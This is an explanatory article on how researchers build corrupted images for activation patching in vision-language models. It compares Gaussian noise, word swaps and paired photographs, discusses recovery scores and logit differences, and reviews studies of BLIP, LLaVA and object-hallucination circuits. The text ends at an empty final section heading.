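# Constructing Corrupted and Counterfactual Images for Activation Patching

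## What a corrupted image is for in activation patching

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network carry a particular piece of information. Each layer of the network produces lists of numbers called activations, or internal states. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how the output changes. Researchers also call the method causal tracing or interchange intervention.

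Most activation patching work has used language models, where the second input is easy to make by changing a word. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) extended the method to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and produces text. A photograph has no word to change, so the experimenter has to decide what the altered picture should look like, and that decision determines much of what the experiment can find.

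### Three runs on one photograph

One image pair in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) consists of a photograph of a puppy lying on grass and a photograph of a goat lying on grass. The model is asked, "Is this a puppy or a goat?"

In the clean run, the model receives the puppy photograph and the question, and the researcher saves its internal states. Suppose the model gives "puppy" a probability of 0.9. In the corrupted run, the model receives the goat photograph with the same question, and the probability of "puppy" falls to 0.1. The patched run starts with the same inputs as the corrupted run, but the researcher overwrites the state at one chosen place, say the vector for the word "puppy" in the question as it leaves the twelfth layer, with the saved state from the clean run. The remaining layers then use that one vector from the puppy run and everything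 else from the goat run. Suppose the probability of "puppy" is now 0.5.

The layers of these models pass information between positions, so by the twelfth layer the vector for "puppy" can contain what earlier layers extracted from the photograph. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a state copied from a late layer already contains the results of clean computation in all the layers before it. A large effect at layer twelve therefore shows that the information is there by layer twelve, but an earlier layer may have extracted it.

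The researcher repeats the patched run for every layer and position, or for finer parts such as single attention heads (the units that move information between positions). The map of these effects is the localization result.

### Scoring a patch

Palit and colleagues score each patch by the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

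With the numbers above, the score is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original answer. Some studies skip the division. Golovanevsky and colleagues report the patched probability minus the corrupted probability, which would be 0.4 here, so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

Dividing by the difference between the clean and corrupted probabilities makes the score unstable when the altered image barely changes the answer's probability. With a clean probability of 0.90, a corrupted one of 0.88 and a patched one of 0.86, recovery is −1, even though patching changed the probability by only 0.02. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, keep only pairs in which the model answers correctly for both images, and clip the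 score to the range from 0 to 1. However, clipping makes a component that works against the right answer look the same as one that does nothing.

Probability is also an awkward measure. A model gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and turns these scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to one word's logit can raise that word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the puppy photograph, that is the logit of "puppy" minus the logit of "goat". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the same measure and normalize it with the same formula, so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

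### Patching in both directions

Researchers can also copy states in the other direction, from the corrupted goat run into the clean puppy run, and look for patches that break the answer "puppy". Heimersheim and Nanda call copying from clean to corrupted "denoising" and copying from corrupted to clean "noising", whether or not the altered image contains any noise. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

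The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model answers "puppy" only if one component has detected floppy ears and another has detected a short muzzle. Restoring either one alone in the goat run doesn't bring back the answer, because the other still carries goat information, so the sufficiency test misses both. Damaging either one in the puppy run breaks the answer, so the necessity test finds both. Now suppose that ears or muzzle alone would be enough. Restoring either one then brings back the answer, and damaging only one doesn't break it, so the sufficiency test finds both and the necessity test misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this second case occurs in real language models, where backup attention heads take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. The backup heads usually compensate only partly. In one study they cite, the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost effect.

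With a puppy and a goat, the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are partly a convention, because each photograph has a right answer. This lets Salazar and colleagues copy states from the altered image into the run on the original and measure how far the probability of the altered image's answer rises. In the running example, this would test whether a few goat states are enough to produce "goat". A picture of random noise has no answer to transfer. The altered input can also be the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the image fixed, changes the prompt, and patches in both directions between the two runs.

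### How an image enters a model

The model cuts an image into small squares of pixels, called patches (unrelated to activation patching), and turns each into a vector called a patch embedding. A vision encoder, which is a stack of layers, then processes these vectors together. An encoder that takes images of 336 × 336 pixels and uses patches of 14 × 14 pixels produces 24 × 24 = 576 patches. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the next step in the common design known from the LLaVA models, in which a small trained module called the projector converts the encoder's output into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words. These vectors, called visual tokens, join the question's tokens in one sequence, which the language model processes as a whole.

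Other models keep the image separate from the text. In BLIP, the model Palit and colleagues studied, the layers that process the question read the image vectors through cross-attention, which connects each text position to the image encoder's output. Llama-3.2-Vision does something similar in 8 of its 40 layers, according to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

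An experimenter can corrupt the image at several points along this route. Changing the pixels affects everything downstream, including the vision encoder. Palit and colleagues altered BLIP's 577 image vectors between the vision encoder and the question-processing layers. Liu and colleagues added random numbers to all the visual tokens at the first layer of the language model. In both designs the vision encoder runs identically in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching a state inside it would have no effect, and the experiment cannot show anything about what the encoder does.

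Recent architectures complicate the choice. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models from Alibaba that feed features from several depths of the vision encoder into several layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of this design, which differ in what they add at the later layers. Adding noise only to the first set of visual tokens would leave these later additions clean, whereas changing the pixels affects all the visual features. Some models have no separate encoder to bypass. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes one of them, Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, which projects groups of patches straight into visual tokens. With any design, it is sensible to check that the corruption has removed the information. Liu and colleagues, whose five models include a Qwen3-VL,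 confirmed that accuracy on yes-or-no questions dropped to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

### The altered image decides what patching can find

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the point with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre lets patching find the parts of the model that process the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian lets it find the parts that process the language. Patching cannot find the parts that process only what the two inputs share.

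A toy model shows how this works for images. It has two components, and its score for each word is the sum of their contributions. Component A responds to any animal by adding 3 to the scores of both "puppy" and "goat". Component B distinguishes puppies from goats. For a puppy it adds 2 to "puppy" and subtracts 2 from "goat", and for a goat it does the reverse. Noise sets the output of both components to zero.

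| Run | "puppy" | "goat" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photograph (clean) | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Goat photograph (corrupted) | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Goat photograph, A restored | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Goat photograph, B restored | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Noise (corrupted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, A restored | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Noise, B restored | 2 | −2 | +4 |

With the goat photograph, A has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Patching B moves the logit difference from −4 to +4. With noise, restoring A raises the score of "puppy" by 3. This effect is real, but the logit difference stays at 0 because the score of "goat" also rises by 3.

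Measuring probability under noise would give a less clear result. Suppose the vocabulary has ten other words, each with a score of 0. The probability of "puppy" is then about 0.92 in the clean run and 0.08 under noise. Restoring A raises it to 0.40 and restoring B raises it to 0.42, which gives recovery scores of 0.38 and 0.40. The two components look about equally important, although only one of them distinguishes a puppy from a goat.

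Both altered images are valid. Noise removes the evidence that the picture shows an animal as well as the evidence that the animal is a puppy, so patching finds both kinds of component. This is useful for studying how the model recognizes animals in general. The goat photograph isolates how the model chooses between the two animals, so it will never reveal component A.

The logit difference can mislead too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the wrong answer usually has a high score in a corrupted run, so a patch that only damages the model can look helpful. They advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well. In the toy model, a patch that knocked out B in the goat run would leave "puppy" and "goat" both at 3. The logit difference would rise from −4 to 0, a recovery score of 0.5, even though no puppy information had entered the run.

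### What a swapped word has that an altered image may lack

Zhang and Nanda replace "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", chosen to have the same number of tokens so that every position in one sentence has a counterpart in the other. Two images may have different numbers of tokens. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces how the Qwen models moved from a fixed input size to one where the number of visual tokens changes with the size of the image. Qwen3-VL produces one token for every 32 by 32 pixels, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), so an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens. An image of 896 by 768 becomes 672, which shifts every word of a question that follows the image by 112 positions. Resizing both images to the same dimensions makes the token counts equal, but it doesn't align the goat's head with the puppy's, so the same token may cover an ear in one picture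 and grass in the other.

The swapped name also changes a single concept, whereas two photographs of different animals on grass will differ in light, camera angle and the grass itself. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that this matters little, because vision encoders identify objects well across different backgrounds. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) disagree in *V-SEAM*, saying that such differences disturb the analysis, and edit one region of a photograph instead. Who is right probably depends on the component, because one that responds to texture or brightness will show up in the comparison whether or not it has anything to do with the animal.

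The swapped sentence, "The Colosseum is in", has a definite answer, Rome, which serves as the wrong answer in the logit difference. Noise does not provide a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the one from the swapped sentence to compute the logit difference under noise. For images, a question that names both options provides the wrong answer, but the model still does not favour "goat" in the noise run, so the patch has no competing answer to overcome.

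Finally, the swapped sentence and a photograph of a goat are both ordinary inputs like those used in training, whereas a vector with random numbers added to it is not. Based on evidence from the language model GPT-2, Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanisms they are trying to observe.

The ways of altering an image differ in how many of these properties they keep:

- Embedding noise: random numbers applied to the image's vectors inside the model, as in the work of Palit and colleagues.
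- Pixel noise: random numbers applied to the photograph itself, before the vision encoder.
- Blur: a smoothed copy of the photograph, adjustable by degrees.
- Blank or random pictures: a black, white or pure-noise image in place of the original, all of which Salazar and colleagues tried.
- Masking: a region covered up, as when *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) hid the pixels of people to remove information about gender.
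- Mirroring: a left-right flip, which exchanges the answers "left" and "right".
- Paired photographs: two natural images that differ, as far as possible, in one concept.
- Drawn scenes: simple shapes on a controlled layout, with one object changed, moved or added.
- Recolouring: the same object in an unusual colour, which *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) pairs with its standard version.
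- Inpainting: a generative model fills in one region, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair.

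## Noise against word swaps in GPT-2

Golovanevsky and colleagues justify avoiding noise in images by citing an experiment on text-only models that Zhang and Nanda published in 2023. It compared two ways of corrupting a sentence, the noise method that had made causal tracing popular a year earlier and swapping a word. Most of the tests used GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

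### The noise recipe

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings (word vectors) of the subject, the Space Needle. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's word embeddings, and they drew ten samples of it for each prompt. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 percent to 8.47 percent.

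Meng and colleagues then restored clean states one place at a time. The largest effects in the middle of the network came from the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Restoring a run of ten of these layers at the last token of the subject raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for attention layers at that token. They hypothesized that the middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject.

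They also checked whether the result depended on the exact noise. Using one standard deviation of noise instead of three hardly changed the answers, leaving too small a gap to measure. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings worked, though its effects were smaller, and adding noise to one more word after the subject gave much the same map. Because all of these variants are noise, the tests couldn't reveal a problem shared by every kind of noise.

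### Two corruptions in parallel

Zhang and Nanda ran the missing control by testing word swaps and three-standard-deviation noise on the same prompts. Their swaps kept the number of tokens the same, a method they call "symmetric token replacement".

The factual recall experiments used 145 pairs of prompts, mostly with GPT-2 XL. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", with the answers "Paris" and "Kyoto". Each sentence served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0 percent.

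The other main task used the smallest GPT-2 and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out which attention heads solve this task, so Zhang and Nanda could compare their results with a known mechanism. Its main parts are:

- Duplicate-token heads, which respond to the second "John" by attending to the first one.
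- S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name-mover heads attend. The S stands for the subject, John.
- Name-mover heads, which act at the end of the sentence and copy the name they attend to into the answer. Negative name-mover heads work against the right answer.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 such sentences. One method replaced it with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, and the other added noise to the word's embedding. They then restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

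They scored both tasks with probability and the logit difference. For the heads they also used KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions for all possible next words are from those in the clean run.

### What each method marked

On the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. Under noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the earlier result, but under word swaps the peak was barely noticeable. The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under word swaps, depending on how many layers they restored together, and the gap appeared with both probability and the logit difference. When they restored single layers, neither method gave a strong peak in the middle of the network.

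Part of this gap could be harmless, because noise can reveal components that a swap leaves untouched, like component A in the toy model of puppies and goats. But component A got no credit under the logit difference, and the gap here remains under that measure, so something else probably contributes to it.

The results for attention heads were closer. Zhang and Nanda label each head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is a head in the tenth layer.

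| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Word swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Word swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
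| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With the logit difference as the measure, the lists of heads from noise and word swaps differ only by the duplicate-token head 3.0. With the other two measures, noise misses 8.10, an S-inhibition head, and 9.9, a name-mover head. It also marks head 0.10 as harmful. Neither method finds the other two name-mover heads, 9.6 and 10.0, so neither recovers the full mechanism.

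One of the differences comes from the scoring. After a word swap, the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run is only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. That is about the detection threshold, and head 11.10 falls just short of it. Under noise the probability of "Mary" is still about 0.13, so a harmful head can lower it by more. The same could happen with photographs if the goat picture brings the probability of "puppy" close to zero, in which case that measure will miss heads that work against "puppy".

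### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda base their suspicion that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms on two observations from the sentences about John and Mary.

The first concerns head 0.10. In a clean run, it attends from the second "John" to the first and signals that the name is a repeat, which helps the model answer. Under noise, this attention pattern largely disappears. Restoring the head's clean output then makes the answer worse by all three measures, although the effect passes the detection threshold only for probability and KL divergence. Word swaps do not produce this reversal. Zhang and Nanda think the head is vulnerable to noise because it sits in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly.

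In clean runs, the name-mover heads give on average 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". After a word swap, they behave the same way with the two names exchanged. Under noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". An even split isn't strong evidence on its own, since a head working normally might do the same if it had no information about which name was repeated.

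Zhang and Nanda ran a better test by restoring the outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name-mover heads, and checking whether the name-mover heads recovered. After a word swap, the name-mover heads' attention returned almost to normal and the normalized logit difference rose to 1.04, where 1 is the clean run. With noise, the attention did not return to normal and the logit difference reached only 0.49. Zhang and Nanda attribute this to noise also sending corrupted information to the name-mover heads by other routes, which the restored S-inhibition heads can't correct.

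This shows that noise changes more of the computation than the swap does. It doesn't show that the internal states are off-distribution, because Zhang and Nanda did not measure how far the states were from ordinary ones. Extra routes could also carry missing information normally. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and ask for further work on the hypothesis.

### Noise does not always exaggerate

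On arithmetic problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping the numbers for other random numbers gave sharper peaks than adding noise, the reverse of the pattern in factual recall. The peaks were up to four times sharper for addition and subtraction, while for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Noise did worse on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45. Swapping "45" for "01" marked heads 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1 as important by every measure, and earlier studies had found all three. Noise marked 7.10 and 9.1 but never 8.11, and it also marked several heads that the swap didn't.

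In the task about John and Mary, the choice of word to corrupt mattered more than the choice of method. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", both methods found all three name-mover heads by the logit difference and produced identical lists, which no longer included the S-inhibition heads. Corrupting the second "John" removes the information about which name is repeated, while corrupting the first two names removes the names that the model has to copy.

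### Later work on language models

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) studied a different type of language model and replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé instead of adding noise, which might cause disruption. It still found strong effects in the early-middle layers at the last subject token. MLP outputs also mattered there in Pythia-2.8b, the transformer it used for comparison. This suggests that the early site is real, even if noise inflated its size in GPT-2 XL.

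*The Hydra Effect* (2023) argues more generally that states from a run on another real input are probably the most principled replacement, because the model produces them naturally. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had seen little recent use, partly because it sometimes fails to corrupt the answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still used the three-standard-deviation recipe, and again found an early site in the MLP layers. Two further analyses, one using gradients and one disabling MLP layers, found the same site. Checks like these are sensible for anyone who has to use noise.

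*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) offers an alternative to both methods. Li and Janson distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", which is inserting misleading information that the rest of the model then acts on. To reduce spoofing, they replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant vector, trained so that restoring a component brings back as much of the right answer as possible. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the probability of the right answer from 30.6 to 8.7 percent, while noise lowered it to 12.3 percent.

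The constant also gave a clearer map. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6 percent of the lost probability with the constant and up to 20.2 percent with noise. In layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise. Noise blurred the result here, but for the MLP layers it had produced a sharper peak than word swaps, so a sharp peak is poor evidence that the corruption was a good one. The constant need not match any real word, so a corrupted input can be useful without being natural.

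### What carries over to images

The GPT-2 results give image researchers a reason to compare noise with a natural alternative before they trust a localization result, but they don't establish that noise gives misleading results on images. Golovanevsky and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda's study as a demonstration that noise can produce "illusory" results, which overstates its claim. Zhang and Nanda consider it conceivable that noise could lead to illusory or inflated results, but they explicitly say they are not describing the noise results that way.

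Noise might affect images differently than words. The first layer of a language model only ever receives vectors from a fixed vocabulary, so adding noise to a word produces a vector the model has never seen. Visual tokens vary continuously from picture to picture, so a little noise on them may look like ordinary variation. On the other hand, the GPT-2 experiments added noise to one word or a short name, while Palit and colleagues added it to all of BLIP's image vectors at once.

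Direct evidence from images is still limited. *Where To Look?* (2026) traced the vision encoders of several VLMs with two corruptions, diffusion noise and blur. The main finding, that causal importance correlated only weakly with spatial alignment, held under both. The measured causal contributions did depend on the corruption, and in LLaVA-NeXT the correlation changed from 0.04 under noise to −0.02 under blur. Neither corruption resembles a word swap, so the comparison doesn't test whether a natural alternative would do better.

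A word swap has an obvious image counterpart only if the two images can be aligned. Alignment can be a problem even with text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from damaged prompts, left two kinds of damage out of its patching experiments because they changed the number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback when alignment fails or no similar word exists, and that exception covers many photographs.

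How closely the two images must align depends on where the researcher patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues patch activations at the words of the question, which are the same in both runs, so the puppy and the goat don't have to be in the same part of the picture. Patching individual visual tokens requires the animals to line up, and two separate photographs will rarely match that closely.

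## Gaussian noise on BLIP's image embeddings and on LLaVA's pixels

With Gaussian noise, the clean and corrupted runs start from the same photograph, so each visual token covers the same part of the image in both, and a researcher can patch any token without finding a matching picture. The researcher still has to decide how strong to make the noise and whether to add it before or after the vision encoder. Teams have made these choices very differently, and some have not reported them.

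### The causal tracing tool for BLIP

Palit and colleagues call their software the first causal tracing tool for a VLM. BLIP's question encoder and answer decoder have 12 layers each. The encoder reads the image through cross-attention, and the decoder turns the encoded question into a one-word answer.

The questions came from COCO-QA, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs. BLIP answered 80 percent of the colour questions correctly, 26 percent of the location questions and 3 percent of the counting questions. The counting score is low largely because BLIP tends to write numbers as digits while the dataset spells them out. Palit and colleagues kept only the colour questions, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because they wanted to trace a task the model does well.

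For the corrupted run, they multiplied all 577 patch embeddings by noise from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation ν, whereas the GPT-2 recipe adds the noise. They then restored one token at one layer at a time and calculated the recovery score.

To choose ν, they tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs per question, and averaged the recovery scores over all layers and tokens. The average fell as ν rose, barely changed at very large values, and was negative at a few. They chose ν = 5 because too little noise would make patching trivial and too much would make restoration impossible.

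This procedure chooses the noise by how well patching works, which is what the experiment is supposed to measure. BLIP's accuracy on the corrupted images would have been a more independent criterion, since it directly measures whether the model can still identify the colour.

### Rescaling or scrambling

Palit and colleagues write that they sample "a single instance of noise" for each image and multiply every patch's embedding by it. This suggests one random number for the whole image, but it could also mean an array with a separate random number for each entry of each embedding.

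Multiplying every entry by the same number changes only the image's scale and sign, while multiplying each entry by its own number scrambles the image. Suppose a patch showing a cow has the vector (2, 1) and a patch showing grass has (1, 2). Multiplying everything by −4 gives (−8, −4) and (−4, −8), which keeps the cow's ratio of 2 to 1 and the grass's ratio of 1 to 2. Multiplying the cow's entries by 6 and −4 and the grass's by −2 and 3 gives (12, −4) and (−2, 6), which loses both ratios.

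With ν = 5, a single number would be negative in about 42 percent of draws, reversing every vector. In about 8 percent of draws, it would fall between 0.5 and 1.5, leaving the image almost unchanged.

Rescaling could still change BLIP's answer. Cross-attention scores how well a question word matches each image vector, turns the scores into weights with an exponential function, and uses those weights to average information from the image vectors. Multiplying every vector by 6 would push most of the weight onto the best-matching patch, and multiplying by −4 would push it onto the worst-matching one. The answer would then be wrong even though the vectors still contained the colour, and patching would show where BLIP is sensitive to the scale and sign of its input. Only scrambling would come close to removing the colour.

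One of the paper's formulas makes this harder to resolve. In it, the corrupted embedding is ν times the clean one, so ν = 1 would leave the image unchanged and ν = 0 would erase it. But Palit and colleagues treat ν = 0 as no corruption, which fits noise with a mean of 1 better.

They admit they don't understand why BLIP's components differ in their sensitivity to noise, or why raising ν doesn't steadily reduce performance. If they did use one number per image, part of the answer could be that attention saturates, because once nearly all the weight is on one patch, multiplying by an even larger number hardly changes the weights. Another possible cause is the recovery score, which becomes erratic when noise happens to leave the answer's probability close to its clean value.

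### Why only BLIP's last layers seemed to matter

In the question encoder, only the final layer had a large effect, and it had one at every question token. In the decoder, the last three layers mattered most. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process vision and language independently until the final layer, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that still have a small effect.

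Part of the pattern follows from the set-up. The decoder reads only the question encoder's final output, so restoring that output at every token would reproduce the clean answer, and restoring it at one token should partly recover that answer. The state at the answer position in the decoder's last layer determines the answer, so restoring it guarantees full recovery.

BLIP's architecture also suggests how later layers could override earlier ones. If a researcher restores one question token after the third layer, the remaining nine layers attend to the corrupted image again, and each can add wrong information to the token. The restored token also mixes with other question tokens that are still corrupted. A token restored after the final layer avoids both problems because no layers follow.

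Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, degraded photographs with noise, blur or low light and traced seven models that put the image and text in one sequence. Restoring all the image tokens in an early layer of the language model brought back the answer, but this stopped working at a later layer that varied between models. Restoring the tokens early gives every later layer clean image tokens to use, whereas patching BLIP's question tokens leaves the corrupted image in place.

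However, the closest counterpart to BLIP's question tokens in these models is the text after the image. When Bhutani and colleagues restored all of those text tokens, the effect grew with depth. In early layers, the text tokens hold little information from the image, so there is little to restore. BLIP's early layers could look unimportant for the same reason, even if nothing undoes the restoration.

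Llama-3.2-Vision is a better test because its language model also attends to the image through cross-attention at several depths. Liu and colleagues looked for components whose restoration has a larger effect when the model answers correctly than when it answers wrongly. The strongest one in this model was the attention output of layer 3, a cross-attention layer. Restoring an early component can therefore have a detectable effect even though later layers attend to the corrupted image. The components found in this model had an average effect of 0.13 logits, the smallest of the five models tested, while the others ranged from 0.51 to 1.59. The later cross-attention might have weakened the effect, but differences in the scale of the models' logits could also explain the gap.

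The explanation is plausible but unproven for BLIP. A direct test would run BLIP on the clean image and switch off cross-attention after a chosen layer. If BLIP still answered correctly with only the first few layers attending to the image, then those layers collect the colour information, and the corrupted run was undoing the restorations. If it no longer answered correctly, BLIP collects that information in later layers. Palit and colleagues did not run this test, although they suggested restoring several places at once.

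### Noise on the whole photograph

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, applied noise before the vision encoder. They call their method fine-grained cross-modal causal tracing (FCCT). They chose 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes, and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat yes-or-no questions about objects that were present, in the form "Is there a … in the image?" They calculated the recovery score from the probability of "yes".

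Li and colleagues sorted the tokens into seven groups:

- Early visual tokens, which come before the object's region and serve as a control.
- Object visual tokens, which cover the object.
- Late visual tokens, which come after the object's region.
- Early text tokens, near the boundary between the image and the question.
- Object text tokens, which name the object.
- Late text tokens, towards the end of the question.
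- The last token, from which the model produces its answer.

For each group, they restored the attention output, the MLP output or the whole hidden state at one of 32 layers. That makes 672 patched runs for every question.

The main finding is that restoring the last token's attention output in the middle layers had a strong effect. Li and colleagues concluded that attention gathers information about the object there. For the MLP layers, they describe a shift from the object's visual tokens in early layers to the object's name in middle layers and the last token in deep layers. Similarly, the visual tokens' hidden states mattered in layers 0 to 10 and the last token's in layers 18 to 31.

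Any corruption would produce roughly the same hidden-state result, because clean visual tokens in an early layer give the later layers a nearly clean image, and the last token's state in the final layer determines the answer. The attention result is more informative because the set-up doesn't force the effect to appear in the middle layers. It is also surprising that a single token has this effect, since the object can cover many visual tokens.

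Li and colleagues call their noise "controlled" but do not state its standard deviation, so readers cannot repeat the experiment exactly or judge whether the corrupted photographs were slightly grainy or unrecognizable.

### When the right answer is always "yes"

Every question was about an object in the picture, so the clean answer was always "yes". This makes it hard to tell whether a model recognizes the object or tends to answer "yes" regardless.

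Suppose a model is asked whether a photograph shows a dog, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.3 on the noisy one. Restoring some component raises it to 0.6, a recovery score of 0.5. The component might carry evidence of a dog, or it might carry a signal that the picture is clear enough to answer confidently, which would make the model more willing to say "yes" to anything. Asking about a giraffe that isn't in the picture would distinguish these possibilities. If the same patch raises the probability of "yes" to that question by just as much, the component does not carry evidence of a dog in particular.

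Damage to a model's visual processing can shift its answers in this way. When Liu and colleagues completely switched off the components that support correct answers in five VLMs, four of them had 50 percent accuracy and no false "yes" answers, which is the result of always saying "no" on a balanced set of questions. The fifth, InternVL3-8B, behaved more like random guessing. Pixel noise is a different kind of damage and may make some models say "yes" more often, so researchers need to check the direction of the shift in each experiment.

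A general leaning towards "yes" or "no" would affect the answer most directly at the last token, so the main finding of Li and colleagues is vulnerable to this problem. They also have supporting evidence that doesn't depend on noise. In ordinary runs on 3,000 questions, the last token's attention to the object's visual tokens and to its name rose sharply around layer 15.

They also used their map to improve the models. They took the last token's attention and MLP outputs from the three highest-scoring layers and added them to later layers, with larger weights for layers with higher recovery scores. They tested this on POPE, a benchmark that asks about both present and absent objects. On its hardest questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 78.96 to 85.17 percent. Accuracy was 78.46 percent when they restricted the method to the first ten layers and 80.42 percent when they restricted it to the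 last ten.

Li and colleagues also report the F1 score, which depends on both missed objects and false reports. If half of the questions concern absent objects, the two measures imply that LLaVA missed about 21 percent of present objects instead of 27 percent, and falsely reported about 9 percent of absent ones instead of 15 percent. The gain was therefore not simply a shift towards "yes", and it is good evidence that the middle layers help the model recognize objects. The evidence that the exact recovery scores matter is weaker, because the method still reached 84.42 percent without using them as weights.

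### Noise on visual tokens in four model families

Liu and colleagues added noise after the vision encoder to study object hallucination, in which a VLM reports an object that isn't in the picture. They tested five models: Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6, Llama-3.2-Vision and two sizes of InternVL3. For each image, they measured the standard deviation of the clean visual tokens and added Gaussian noise with three times that standard deviation.

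They then restored one attention or MLP layer at a time and measured the effect on the logit difference, using 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial set, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. They called components with a larger effect on correctly answered questions the "visual grounding pathway" and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers the "hallucination pathway". After a statistical filter, 26 to 48 components remained in each model.

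Restoring a grounding component raised the logit difference on correctly answered questions by an average of 0.13 to 1.59, depending on the model, and lowered it by 0.07 to 1.08 on questions with hallucinated answers. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that language priors have taken over the components that normally carry visual evidence.

The sign change has a simpler interpretation. Liu and colleagues themselves point out that restoring clean states moves the corrupted run towards whatever the model answered in the clean run. When that answer was wrong, the patch favours the wrong answer. The effect of any component that carries the model's answer would therefore change sign, whatever caused the hallucination.

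The study's intervention on ordinary images is better evidence. Liu and colleagues scaled down the outputs of the hallucination pathway without adding noise. False reports of absent objects fell by 40 to 76 percent, and accuracy dropped by at most 2 points. Scaling down randomly chosen components did not reduce false reports. Tracing with noise therefore found components that matter when the model processes clean images.

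The function of those components is less clear. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the intervention reduced the rate of false reports from 18.4 to 4.4 percent, but accuracy barely changed, from 84.8 to 84.6 percent. If half of the test questions are about present objects, as in the set Liu and colleagues used for tuning, these numbers imply that the model recognized 88.0 percent of present objects before the intervention and only 73.6 percent after. The same calculation for InternVL3-8B gives a drop from 92.4 to 78.4 percent. Both models made fewer false reports mainly because they said "no" more often, so the hallucination pathway could partly be a general tendency to say "yes".

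### Noise inside the vision encoder

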